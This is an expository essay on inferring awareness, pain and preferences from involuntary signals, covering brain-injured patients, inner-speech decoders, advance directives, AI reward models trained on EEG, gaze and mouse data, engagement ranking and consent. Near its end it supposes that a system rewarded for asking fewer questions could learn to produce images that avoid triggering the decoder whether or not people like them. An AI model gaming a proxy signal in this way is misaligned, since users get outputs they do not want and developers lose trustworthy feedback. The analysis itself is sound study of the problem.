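The cue was the same for "yes" and "no", so it can't have caused the difference in activity. Because "no" had its own image, the researchers could distinguish it from a failure to respond. Five of their 54 patients could produce the imagery on request. The one they questioned answered five of six questions correctly, and the scan showed no clear response to the last.

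Graham describes a patient who used mental imagery to give his name, the year, his location and the name of a support worker he had met only after his accident. He also answered that he enjoyed watching hockey on television and was not in pain. Nobody could check these two answers, but his accuracy on the others is a reason to believe them.

### How many unresponsive patients can follow commands?

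Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined data on 353 adults from six centres. At the bedside, 241 of them showed no response to spoken commands. When researchers gave these patients mental tasks during fMRI or EEG, 60 (25%) produced the appropriate brain activity. Neurologists use the term *cognitive motor dissociation* when patients follow commands covertly but show no visible response.

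The figure of one in four comes from 241 patients, including 101 who had shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among the 140 in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (20%) responded. The rate ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which recruited different patients and used different tasks and analyses.

| Tests used | Patients with no visible response to commands | Patients who followed commands covertly |
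|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 61 | 11 (18%) |
| EEG only | 101 | 13 (13%) |
| Both | 79 | 36 (46%) |

Patients who had both tests had two chances to respond. But if the tests were independent and the patients similar, we would expect about 29% to respond to at least one, so the patients who had both probably differed in other ways. The fMRI and EEG results agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the two methods measure different things.

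The tests also miss many patients. Of the 112 people who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. The tasks require several minutes of concentration, and the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms. Suppose the tests detect 38% of patients who can follow commands and give a false alarm for 5% of those who can't. If a patient initially has a 50% chance of being able to follow commands, a positive result raises that chance to about 88%, but a negative result lowers it only to about 39%.

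Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, describes a patient who failed an imagery test but reported after recovering that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Systems that use brain signals can also fail for people with *locked-in syndrome*, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* describes an EEG system that people control by attending to a spoken "yes" or "no". It worked for 17 of 18 healthy volunteers but for none of three patients who were locked in after brainstem injuries.

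According to Mass General, the European Academy of Neurology recommends that when tests disagree, doctors diagnose the highest level of consciousness that any of them suggests. This makes doctors less likely to treat a conscious patient as unconscious, but it also means that each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. If five independent tests each had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 23% of patients who were not aware would have at least one positive result.

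### Can a "yes" or "no" settle a treatment decision?

A patient who correctly answers that it is 2026 may still be unable to decide whether to continue life support. *Empowering the voiceless* (Istace, 2022) explains that doctors usually look for four abilities before accepting someone's consent: understanding the relevant information, appreciating what each option would mean for them, reasoning about the options and communicating a choice. Imagery gives a patient a way to communicate a choice, but it doesn't by itself show that they have the other three abilities.

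Peterson and colleagues have proposed giving patients a short piece of medical information and then asking yes-or-no questions about it. Correct answers to factual questions could show understanding, and answers about hypothetical situations could show reasoning or appreciation. The team calls the proposal speculative and says it may not be feasible. These patients tire quickly, and a scanner session allows only a few questions.

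Repeating a question can reduce the risk of misreading the answer. Suppose a system reads each answer correctly 80% of the time, and doctors ask both "Do you want treatment to continue?" and "Do you want treatment to stop?" If the errors are independent and either wish was equally likely beforehand, two answers in favor of continuing raise the probability that the patient meant this from 80% to about 94%. But repetition won't help if the patient misunderstands both questions.

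A larger problem, which Istace also raises, is that the doctor chooses the questions. A patient might answer "yes" to stopping treatment because they are in pain, even though they would rather continue with a stronger painkiller. The patient cannot say so unless someone asks about painkillers.

*Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* argues that doctors could in principle use a scanner to assess decision-making capacity, and that the required level of capacity should depend on what is at stake. This seems right. A single "yes" is enough for choosing music, and a patient who signals that they are in pain should usually get pain relief. Refusing life support would require consistent answers on several days and much better evidence of understanding. Few patients could meet that standard now, because communication by mental imagery is still largely experimental (*Towards the use of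 functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool*).

### Decoding inner speech

People who are paralysed but clearly conscious can use faster methods. In some trials, surgeons have implanted electrodes in areas of the brain involved in speech, and a decoder converts the activity produced by *trying* to speak into text. Trying to speak can be tiring, so researchers have also tested whether users could imagine speaking instead. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, two participants silently said one of eight words, two of them invented, and a decoder identified the word correctly 79% of the time for one participant and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

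Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, went on to decode whole sentences. They recorded from four people, three with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a form of motor neurone disease) and one who had had a stroke. Inner speech produced activity similar to that of attempted speech, but weaker. Three participants then silently spoke sentences that appeared on a screen while a decoder converted them to text. The researchers measured its performance by the word error rate:

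word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the intended sentence

| Vocabulary | Participants | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 3 | 14%, 24% and 33% |
| 125,000 words | 2 | 26% to 54% |

A sentence decoded with a low error rate can still contain a serious mistake. If someone thinks "I do not want it" and the decoder produces "I do want it", the error rate is only 20%. The system uses a language model that favours likely word sequences, so a wrong sentence can sound natural. Users therefore need a reliable way to reject a sentence before anyone acts on it.

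Kunz and colleagues also tested whether they could decode inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. One participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same directions. Before she moved, decoders could identify each direction better than chance, apparently because she was repeating the directions to herself. The decoders couldn't do this when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised a line drawing. Accuracy rose when the researchers told her to remember the arrows in words rather than as a picture. In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

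These tasks limited what the participants were likely to be saying to themselves, and for the counting test the researchers allowed the decoder to produce only numbers. The decoder did much worse with freer thought. It produced more words when participants were asked to think about something like a favourite film quotation than when they were asked to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues didn't publish it, partly because they couldn't tell whether it represented what the participants were thinking.

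To prevent unintended output, the researchers gave one participant a mental password, "chittychittybangbang". The system displayed a sentence only if it detected that she had silently said the password first. In 80 trials, half with the password and half without, it responded correctly 79 times (98.75%). The researchers also trained decoders of attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence, which worked well on recorded data. The password doesn't fully protect mental privacy, because it blocks only the output and the electrodes continue to record.

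The password also makes it clearer when inner speech is meant as an answer. People silently repeat song lyrics, rehearse arguments they reject and imagine what someone else might say. A decoder could correctly read "I want to die" while a patient was remembering a line from a play and not trying to tell anyone anything. The patient uses the password to indicate that they intend to communicate the next sentence.

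### Measuring pain without words

Babies can't follow instructions to use a password or imagine playing tennis, and people with advanced dementia may be unable to. Nurses often assess pain in both groups with observational scales. The PAINAD scale for dementia gives up to two points each for laboured breathing, distressed sounds, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console. The Premature Infant Pain Profile combines three facial movements with heart rate and blood oxygen, and adjusts for the baby's maturity and alertness.

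When researchers can't check a pain measure against what people say, they use several weaker tests:

| Test | What a good result shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two observers score the same person | The scale gives consistent scores | Both observers may mistake fear for pain |
| Observers compare a heel prick with a nappy change | Scores rise during a painful event | The baby may be startled rather than in pain |
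| Observers score the person before and after a painkiller | Distress falls after treatment | The drug may be a sedative, or the distress may have passed anyway |
| Researchers compare the scale with an older one | The two scales agree | They may share the same faults |
| Researchers test it on people with milder dementia who can describe their pain | Scores match what those people say | The relation may change as dementia progresses |

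Giving a painkiller is most informative when there is a comparison group. In a Norwegian trial, Husebo and colleagues (2011) found that nursing-home residents with dementia who were given pain treatment became less agitated than those who received their usual care. Most of the treated residents received only paracetamol, which isn't a sedative, so pain had probably been causing some of the agitation.

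Signals can also conflict. Slater and colleagues (2010) gave newborn babies either a sugar solution or water before a heel prick. The babies who had sugar scored lower on the Premature Infant Pain Profile, but their brain responses to the prick were about the same. The sugar may have relieved their pain or only reduced their facial expressions. The brain recordings can't show which, because Mouraux and Iannetti found that, in adults, painless events that are equally striking can produce similar responses.

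The criterion problem also affects automated facial analysis. PainChek, a smartphone application for people with dementia, uses a short video to detect nine facial movements, and a carer completes the rest of a 42-item checklist. Its developers tested it against the Abbey Pain Scale, which also relies on an observer's judgement. The application can still be useful if it is quicker, or if it prompts busy staff to check someone they would otherwise overlook.

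Doctors disagree about whether patients with severe brain injuries experience pain at all. Many think that a vegetative patient's grimace is a reflex, and in 1994 an American task force said that patients in a persistent vegetative state cannot feel pain. *Pain Perception in Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome* reports that painful stimuli produce distinctive brain responses in these patients, but that there is no consensus on whether they feel pain. Hawkins recommends seriously considering pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, and weighing it against the risk of making them less alert.

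Doctors can justify treating a patient for pain without being certain that the patient is in pain. If leaving pain untreated is four times as bad as giving a drug unnecessarily, they should give the drug whenever the probability of pain exceeds 20%. An ambiguous grimace could be enough to justify the drug, although it would be very weak evidence about whether the patient wants to go on living.

### When a contented patient has refused treatment

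Some people state their wishes in writing before they lose the ability to speak. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed the case of Margo, who has severe dementia and doesn't recognise her family but seems delighted with life. Suppose that before her illness she signed an *advance directive*, a document that sets out which treatments a person would accept. In it she refused life-saving treatment if she were ever in this condition. She now has pneumonia, and she will die without antibiotics, which would easily cure it.

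Dworkin distinguishes *experiential interests*, in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from *critical interests*, in what a person believes makes their life good as a whole. By Graham's account, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person's critical interests matter more to how well their life goes than their experiential interests.
2. People can still have critical interests when they are no longer aware of them.
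3. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so nothing has replaced the view she expressed in her directive.
4. Following the directive therefore respects her autonomy and is better for her overall, even though she is enjoying life.

Dworkin calls the authority of such earlier decisions *precedent autonomy*. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he accepts that letting Margo die may seem cruel, but thinks ignoring her directive would be crueller.

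In *Advance Care Planning*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues for limiting the power of advance directives for three reasons: people often sign them without being well informed, they are bad at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and following a directive can harm the person who now has dementia. She also raises the possibility that a directive discriminates against a person's later self. Someone horrified by the thought of dementia may not give enough weight to the pleasures still available to a person who has it.

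Margo's smiles and relaxed posture are evidence about her experiential interests. They support Dresser's case for treating her, but Dworkin has already granted that she is happy. He could accept every sensor reading and still recommend following the directive. Dresser and Dworkin disagree about how much her present happiness should count, and better measurements of it wouldn't settle that.

Signals could matter more if we knew why Margo signed the refusal of treatment. Her contentment removes the reason for the refusal if she expected to be frightened and miserable, but not if she didn't want to live without recognising her children. Her family would have to look for her reason in what she wrote or told them. They would also need to observe her over weeks, since a cheerful afternoon may not be typical.

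Suppose a man asked for every possible treatment, but now cries out whenever nurses move him and seems distressed for most of the day. If Margo's present pleasure should outweigh her directive, then his present distress is a reason to override his request. Trusting bodily signals only when they favour keeping someone alive would be inconsistent.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska challenges Dworkin's third step by arguing that some people with dementia can still form critical interests. A woman who can't manage her money might still think it important to be kind to the other residents. A sensor could detect that she enjoys helping them, but not whether she also values it. Her carers could learn more from what she says about helping, or from whether she keeps doing it when it is tiring.

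Graham similarly argues that the values of patients who are covertly aware after a brain injury may have changed since they last spoke, so they may no longer want what they wanted then. Asking their relatives only partly solves this, since relatives correctly predict people's treatment choices in hypothetical cases about 68% of the time. Graham therefore recommends giving more weight to what the patient is likely to experience now and in the future.

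About 36% of healthy people say they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they had locked-in syndrome. But in a survey of people with the condition, 72% described themselves as happy, though happier patients may have been more willing to take part. In the same survey, 58% didn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 30% of the patients were happy and still didn't want resuscitation. Even a perfect measure of happiness would have misled doctors about what treatment these patients wanted.

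## What happens when AI systems learn from these signals?

Developers commonly train AI systems on people's stated preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two responses to the same request, and a *reward model* learns to score the chosen response higher. Developers then train the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This takes many comparisons, and most users don't provide any. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users click buttons such as a thumbs-up. Some researchers therefore want to use *implicit feedback*, which is information about a person's preferences from behaviour or bodily responses that the person did not give as an answer.

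The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A person looks at what the system has produced while a camera, an EEG cap or a computer mouse records their response.
2. A decoder converts the recording into a score, such as the probability that the person is dissatisfied.
3. The system treats the score as a reward, so that it learns to act in ways that score well, or as a reason to revise what it has just produced.

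Early systems learned from people's faces. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2018 that treated decoded happiness as a positive reward and sadness as a negative one, and another from 2020 that learned from facial expressions and gestures. At about the same time, Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor trained a reward for a simulated car on people's pulse responses to driving.

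### What the decoder learns to predict

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, trained a decoder on pairs of texts, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", by adjusting it to make the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = log(1 + e^−(score of chosen text − score of rejected text))

If the decoder gives both texts the same score, the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen text scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The formula works for any labels, so what the decoder learns depends on what the label "chosen" means.

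Harada and Oseki used EEG from 12 people who had read 400 sentences from film reviews. Their decoder picked the chosen sentence 79.3% of the time from the text alone, 82.9% with EEG added and 75.4% with random noise in place of the EEG. They then used its output to train GPT-2-large, a small, old language model, to write positive film reviews. The resulting model did about as well as one trained on people's explicit ratings.

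But "chosen" here meant the sentence a dataset labelled as more positive. The readers had to work out what each reviewer thought, and someone who hated a film can still recognise a rave review of it. The EEG therefore helped the decoder identify the tone of a text, which is different from what the reader wanted.

Gaze data can have a similar problem. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that adding gaze features to reward models has improved their predictions of people's preferences, and proposes spreading the gaze on each word over the neighbouring words to match how people read. Harada and Oseki note that an earlier gaze-based reward model by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used artificially generated gaze. A program that generates gaze from a text can estimate which words a typical reader would dwell on. This may help a reward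 model process the text, but it can't show whether a particular reader liked it.

### Watching people read

Chang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked AI systems questions. The researchers used ordinary webcams to estimate, about ten times a second, where the workers were looking as they read, and recorded their mouse movements through the website. After excluding workers with poor data, they had 59 people and 695 cases in which someone compared two responses side by side and marked which was better.

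Reward models that used only the text predicted these preferences correctly about 55% of the time, while one that also used gaze and mouse movements was right 64% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model, reached 53% without any training on the data. Both responses usually came from capable systems and had no obvious errors, so the preferences may have depended largely on individual taste.

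The improvement is probably smaller than the rise from 55% to 64%. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the cases they later used to test the model. Without that step, accuracy was 61%. The 64% also came from a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, whereas the 55% came from language models. When the researchers gave the selected features to one of those language models, its accuracy rose only from 55% to 59%. Some features also included mouse movements made while workers were marking their preferences, which may have revealed a little about their answers.

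Even a weak signal could be valuable if it is available from every user. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two responses most users prefer, and each signal correctly identifies a user's preference 64% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 1 ÷ (2 × 0.64 − 1)² ≈ 13 signals are as informative as one accurate answer. Signals from 100 users would then be as informative as nearly eight accurate answers, compared with the one to three that 100 users give voluntarily. At 61% accuracy, they would be as informative as about five. But errors that many users share, such as those caused by page layout, would not cancel out.

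The signals mostly showed how people read. Workers tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to get further through it. The mouse was a good guide to how much of a long response they had read, because they had to move it into the text box to scroll. Gaze was more useful for short responses, which required no scrolling. Workers also read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one, so a decoder's output could reflect the page layout rather than a preference.

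Chang and colleagues then used each source of preferences to train eight small language models. Another AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Improvement after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | Not applicable | 0.11 |
| Text alone | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
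| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |

Mouse data without gaze gave the best result, nearly three times the improvement from text alone. Gaze without mouse data did no better than the workers' own choices. Adding gaze to mouse data slightly improved predictions but made the trained models worse, perhaps because training amplified errors in the webcam data.

Surprisingly, predictions of people's choices made better training material than the choices themselves, possibly because a reward model can average out careless answers. But the comparison wasn't equal. The reward models also supplied a confidence for each prediction, which the training method used to give more weight to clear cases. The workers hadn't said how sure they were, and asking them might have reduced the difference.

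People rated one model's responses to 30 prompts as a check on the AI judge's scores. They agreed that training with mouse and gaze data had improved the model, but they didn't rate the version trained on mouse data without gaze data, so only the AI judge's scores support that version's advantage.

The target was always the preference that workers stated, so the study gives developers a way to estimate an answer when a user doesn't give one, but no reason to overrule a user who does. The reward model can't score a response until someone has read it. This makes training more expensive, since developers have to show people new responses in every round, but it also stops a system from generating millions of responses and keeping whichever the reward model scores highest.

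### Revising a picture until the brain seems satisfied

In Zhang, Shen and colleagues' *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), the signal immediately changes what a system does. Ten healthy participants wore EEG caps while they each judged 130 AI-generated images against their prompts. They rated every image twice, as either satisfying or unsatisfying, and the researchers excluded inconsistent ratings. The best decoder classified the remaining ratings correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

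Excluding inconsistent ratings gives the decoder cleaner labels but also removes the images people were unsure about, so accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary use. The decoder also used brain activity from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the participant pressed a button to give a rating, and that press already gives the person's answer. The system is intended for people who can't press a button, including some with motor neurone disease, but the paper doesn't explain how it would find the right two seconds of brain activity for them.

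When the decoder indicated dissatisfaction, another AI model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt. This could happen up to five times. The EEG indicated only whether to revise the image, so the AI model had to identify what was wrong. With GPT-4o's image generator, the proportion of images people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. With Stable Diffusion XL, a weaker generator, it rose from 3% to 28%.

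These figures compare the final images with the first attempts. Zhang and colleagues report no control in which images went through the same number of revisions without EEG, so the improvement could have come entirely from the AI model's criticisms. The model had instructions to fix anything inconsistent with the prompt, which it could have done without any information about what the viewer thought.

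The decoder could also have helped a lot by stopping the process at the right time. Suppose rewriting the prompt does nothing, and every new image has the same 65% chance of satisfying the viewer. A decoder that is right 80% of the time would still raise the success rate to about 88%, because it would usually accept good images and reject bad ones. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing EEG with random stopping, with the AI model's own judgement of when to stop and, for people who can use one, with a stop button.

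Conversation is harder to decode than pictures because it has no obvious moment to look for a reaction. The pilot study *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) trained decoders on two people who watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target. The decoders classified the jumps with 67% and 64% accuracy. The participants then listened to an AI agent complete sentences with expected or peculiar words, such as "mold" for what a woman tasted in her soup. The decoder's output fluctuated throughout the conversation and showed no clear response to these words. Two people are too few to rule out a relation between the output and the words, but on this result developers have little reason to assume that a decoder of "agreement" will work outside the task it was trained on.

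### Robots and the brain's response to errors

The decoders in that pilot study relied on a response similar to an *error-related potential*, a change in the brain's electrical activity that occurs when a person notices a mistake. It can occur when someone watches a robot make a mistake. This makes it attractive as a reward, because a robot could receive an evaluation of every movement without the person deliberately giving one. But the brain response in the cursor task is larger when an event differs more from what the person expected. If error-related potentials work in the same way, an unexpectedly clever movement might produce one too.

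Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. When the arm was rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions, it never succeeded in the last third of training. It succeeded 39% of the time when EEG feedback was added, and 54% of the time with a detailed, hand-designed reward. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), reports the same experiments with an identical table of results, so it adds no independent evidence.

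Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, ran new simulations and varied the influence of the EEG. They calculated the reward as

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − *p*)

where *p* is the decoded probability that the person perceived an error and α is the weight of the EEG. If *p* is 0.9 and α is 0.3, the robot loses 0.12. Its success rate rose from 22% without EEG to 37% when α was 0.3, then fell to 14% when α was 0.5. At the highest weight, it had the fewest collisions but also failed most often, apparently because it became too cautious. In the earlier paper, the highest weight had worked best. The two papers used different reward formulas and training times, so it isn't clear why their results conflict.

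Both papers used the same EEG recordings, from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment. Nobody watched the simulated robot learn. If the researchers matched recordings of errors to the simulated robot's errors, they must already have had a way to identify those errors, and the EEG was a noisy substitute for it. If they didn't, the feedback was unrelated to what the robot was doing, and something else must explain the improvement. Neither paper resolves this problem or reports a control with shuffled recordings, which would help to settle it.

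Santaniello and colleagues also replayed old recordings, but each one came from a person who had been watching or controlling the robot at that moment. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Adding the decoded signal to the robot's reward made little or no difference. Learning improved when they instead used the signal to adjust the robot's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. The improvement shrank when they corrupted the decoder's output, which is better evidence that the signal itself was useful.

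However, the researchers had trained the decoder to predict whether an action was close to what an expert program would do, and they acknowledge that the participants may have judged the actions differently. A developer who has such a program can use it to label actions without recording anyone's brain. Brain signals would be more useful when people disagree about the right action, for example about how close a robot should come to a vase or a child. Kim and colleagues cite people's preference for a wide clearance as a reason to use EEG, but they judged the robot against a path chosen in advance, not against what the 12 people preferred.

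### What optimising a signal does to endorsement

Most of these studies test whether a decoder is accurate. An AI system that learns from a decoder searches for whatever will get the highest score. This requires more of the decoder, because one that is roughly right about ordinary options can be badly wrong about the options it scores highest.

Suppose a system has 100 options to show a person, such as videos. Each has a level of endorsement *E* and a level of arousal *A*. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The system can't observe either directly. It observes a signal that responds to both, but more strongly to arousal:

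*S* = *E* + 2*A*

The variance of *S* is 1 + 4 + 4ρ = 5 + 4ρ, and its covariance with *E* is 1 + 2ρ. For normally distributed quantities, the expected endorsement of an option with signal *S* is therefore

expected *E* = *S* × (1 + 2ρ) ÷ (5 + 4ρ)

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The highest signal is therefore about 2.51 × √(5 + 4ρ), and substituting this for *S* gives

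expected *E* of the chosen option = 2.51 × (1 + 2ρ) ÷ √(5 + 4ρ)

If endorsement and arousal are uncorrelated, the chosen video's expected endorsement is 2.51 ÷ √5, or about 1.1 standard deviations above average. A system that could observe endorsement would have found a video at 2.5. If the correlation is −0.7, the expected endorsement is 2.51 × (−0.4) ÷ √2.2, or about −0.7, which is worse than choosing at random. In both cases, the chosen video is about 2.2 standard deviations more arousing than average.

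| Number of options | Choosing by endorsement | Choosing by signal, ρ = 0 | Choosing by signal, ρ = −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | −0.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | −0.68 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | −0.87 |

The effect changes sign when ρ, the correlation between arousal and endorsement, is −0.5. Below that, a high signal usually comes from so much arousal that it is evidence against endorsement. More options then make the outcome worse, because the system can find one with a more extreme signal. If arousal and endorsement rise together, as they might for someone choosing a thriller, the signal works well. With a correlation of 0.5, the option with the highest signal out of 100 would have an expected endorsement of 1.9.

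A developer who tested the signal against endorsement could discover a negative relation before using it. The greater danger is that the relation changes afterwards. When ρ is 0, the signal correlates with endorsement at .45, which compares well with many of the results for sweat, faces and brain scans. Suppose the developer validates the signal on a varied collection of videos, and the system then starts recommending or generating videos designed to provoke outrage. If people tend to reject the most arousing of these, the same signal will now pick out videos they would rather not have seen. Optimisation could itself cause this change, because rewarding a system for arousal encourages it to find new ways of producing arousal.

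### Evidence from social media

Social media companies have already optimised for implicit feedback on a large scale, although they mostly use behaviour rather than bodily responses. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Lingering is similar to the reading time that Chang and colleagues measured.

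In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested which posts this ranking selected. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one, so the researchers could compare engagement with stated preferences.

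The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also made users feel worse about their opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected, although Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with chronological order. As in the example, ranking by a signal increased arousal without giving people more of what they said they wanted.

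Both sets of posts reflected users' decisions about whom to follow, so the algorithm seems to have increased the anger beyond what those decisions would explain. This addresses a common defence of the algorithm, that people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. The defence also suggests that these people may like the angry posts, which the researchers could check because they asked users about each post directly.

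The field evidence is less extreme than the case with a correlation of −0.7. The finding about stated preferences concerns political posts, so it doesn't show that people would have rejected the whole ranking. Users felt happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious while reading the algorithm's choices. Some may have said they disliked hostile posts because that seemed the respectable answer, and a quick rating isn't the same as a considered judgment. Asking people what they want can also create a different problem. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by stated preference instead, anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more posts that agreed with their existing views.

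### Keeping the person's answer in the process

One remedy is to use a signal only as far as it predicts what people say they want. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this with engagement. Suppose the system in the example also has a self-report for each video, equal to *E* plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing by the report alone gives an expected endorsement of 1.77. If ρ is 0, the best combination gives the signal a quarter of the report's weight and raises the result only slightly, to 1.87. If ρ then changes to −0.7 and the developer doesn't adjust the weights, the result falls to 1.62, though the report still prevents most of the harm from the signal.

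This requires a report on every option, which developers hope to avoid. They could reduce the number of reports by using the signal only to choose when to ask. Suppose a system produces 1,000 images, the user dislikes 100 of them, and a decoder detects dislike with 80% accuracy, as the one in the earlier chocolate example did for wanting. As in that example, it will flag 80 images correctly and 180 wrongly. If the system revises every flagged image automatically, it will replace 180 images that the user was happy with. If it asks, "Would you like me to change this?", the user gets 180 unnecessary questions but keeps those images. The system asks 260 questions instead of 1,000 and finds 80 of the 100 disliked images.

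However, asking the person doesn't fix a bad signal. In the video example with a correlation of −0.7, suppose the system offers videos in order of their signal until the person accepts one, and the person accepts any video they endorse more than average. This would take three or four questions, and the accepted video would have an average endorsement of about 0.6. Offering videos at random would take about two questions and lead to a higher average endorsement of 0.8. Being able to refuse protects the person from the worst choices, but following the signal still wastes their time.

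The answers can also mislead a developer who uses them as training data. The system asks only about images that the decoder flagged, so the answers leave out the 20 disliked images that it missed. A developer could correct for this by also asking about a random 5% of the unflagged images and giving each of those answers 20 times the weight. The wording of the question can also affect the answer, since "You seem annoyed. Shall I change this?" might persuade someone that they were annoyed. And if the developer rewards the system for asking fewer questions, it could learn to produce images that don't set off the decoder, whether or not people like them.

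## What would valid consent to having one's wants read require?

A system that asks "Would you like me to change this?" has already recorded the person and drawn an inference from the recording, and it needs permission for those steps too. Ethicists usually consider consent valid if the person has the relevant information, understands it, agrees voluntarily and can later withdraw. All four conditions are harder to meet for involuntary signals than for things people know they are handing over, such as a blood sample or an answer to a question.

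Someone wearing a heart-rate sensor can't choose which reactions to reveal, the way they could skip a question on a questionnaire. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, describe privacy as an ability as well as a right, because people protect it by filtering what they disclose. They argue that brain recordings bypass this filter. Recordings of sweat and pupils also bypass it, and recordings of gaze largely do. Consent to a sensor therefore covers reactions to events that nobody foresaw when the person agreed.

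People also cannot know what a future decoder will infer from stored recordings. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) cites studies that used brainwaves, eye movements or heart rate to predict sexual orientation, personality, drug use and mental health conditions. Some of these results may fail outside the laboratory, as many decoders do, but nobody yet knows which. An accurate consent form could only warn that the recordings might reveal more later, so anyone who signed it would be accepting an open-ended risk.

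Companies often don't explain clearly even how they use people's data now. Magee and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of 17 brands of brain-computer interfaces, virtual-reality headsets and fitness wearables. Most policies gave broad purposes, such as "providing the Services". HTC's included "to understand you and your preferences", which could be read as permission to decode wants. People also need to understand how often the inferences are wrong. Some may assume that a wristband shows only how fit they are, while others may assume it can read their minds.

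Agreement isn't fully voluntary if people lose too much by refusing. Chandler points out that it is easy to get people to agree by offering an insurance discount or making a job depend on their cooperation. A pupil whose school requires an attention-tracking headband has even less choice. Refusal may also come to look like a sign of guilt if courts or employers treat volunteering as a sign of innocence. In an Indian case that Chandler describes, a judge reasoned that a guilty man would not have dared to challenge the police to test him with a lie detector and a brain recording.

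Withdrawing consent is easy only for future recordings. Taking off the wristband doesn't retrieve data the company has already passed on, and nine of the brands in the review said they share aggregate or de-identified data with third parties. Once a company has sent someone else an average that includes one person's readings, it has no practical way to remove those readings.

### An assistant with a camera and a wristband

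Suppose Ruth's voice assistant suggests music, films and meals. It uses a camera and a wristband to learn what she likes, so she doesn't have to rate anything. When she set it up, she pressed a single "Agree" button, which covered four things she might have wanted to decide separately.

| Step | Example | What Ruth could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The camera films her face and the wristband records her pulse during dinner | Which sensors run, where and when |
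| Inference | The software concludes that she dislikes a song or is craving chocolate | Which subjects it may draw conclusions about |
| Action | The assistant skips the song or offers to order chocolate | Whether it may act alone, make suggestions or only respond to requests |
| Reuse | The company uses her recordings to train a decoder for advertisers | Whether anyone may use them for another purpose |

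Ruth might let the wristband record her pulse for exercise but not for guessing her mood. She might accept inferences about music but not about alcohol or sex. The same pulse recording could support all of these inferences, so to enforce that second limit the company would have to restrict what its software does with the recording, not just collect less data.

Magee and colleagues recommend that companies ask for explicit agreement in advance and let people change their choices as circumstances change. But if the assistant drew one inference a minute and asked about each, it would ask Ruth 960 questions in a 16-hour day, and she would soon approve them all without reading. It would be better to ask about kinds of inference, and to ask again before using a recording for a new purpose.

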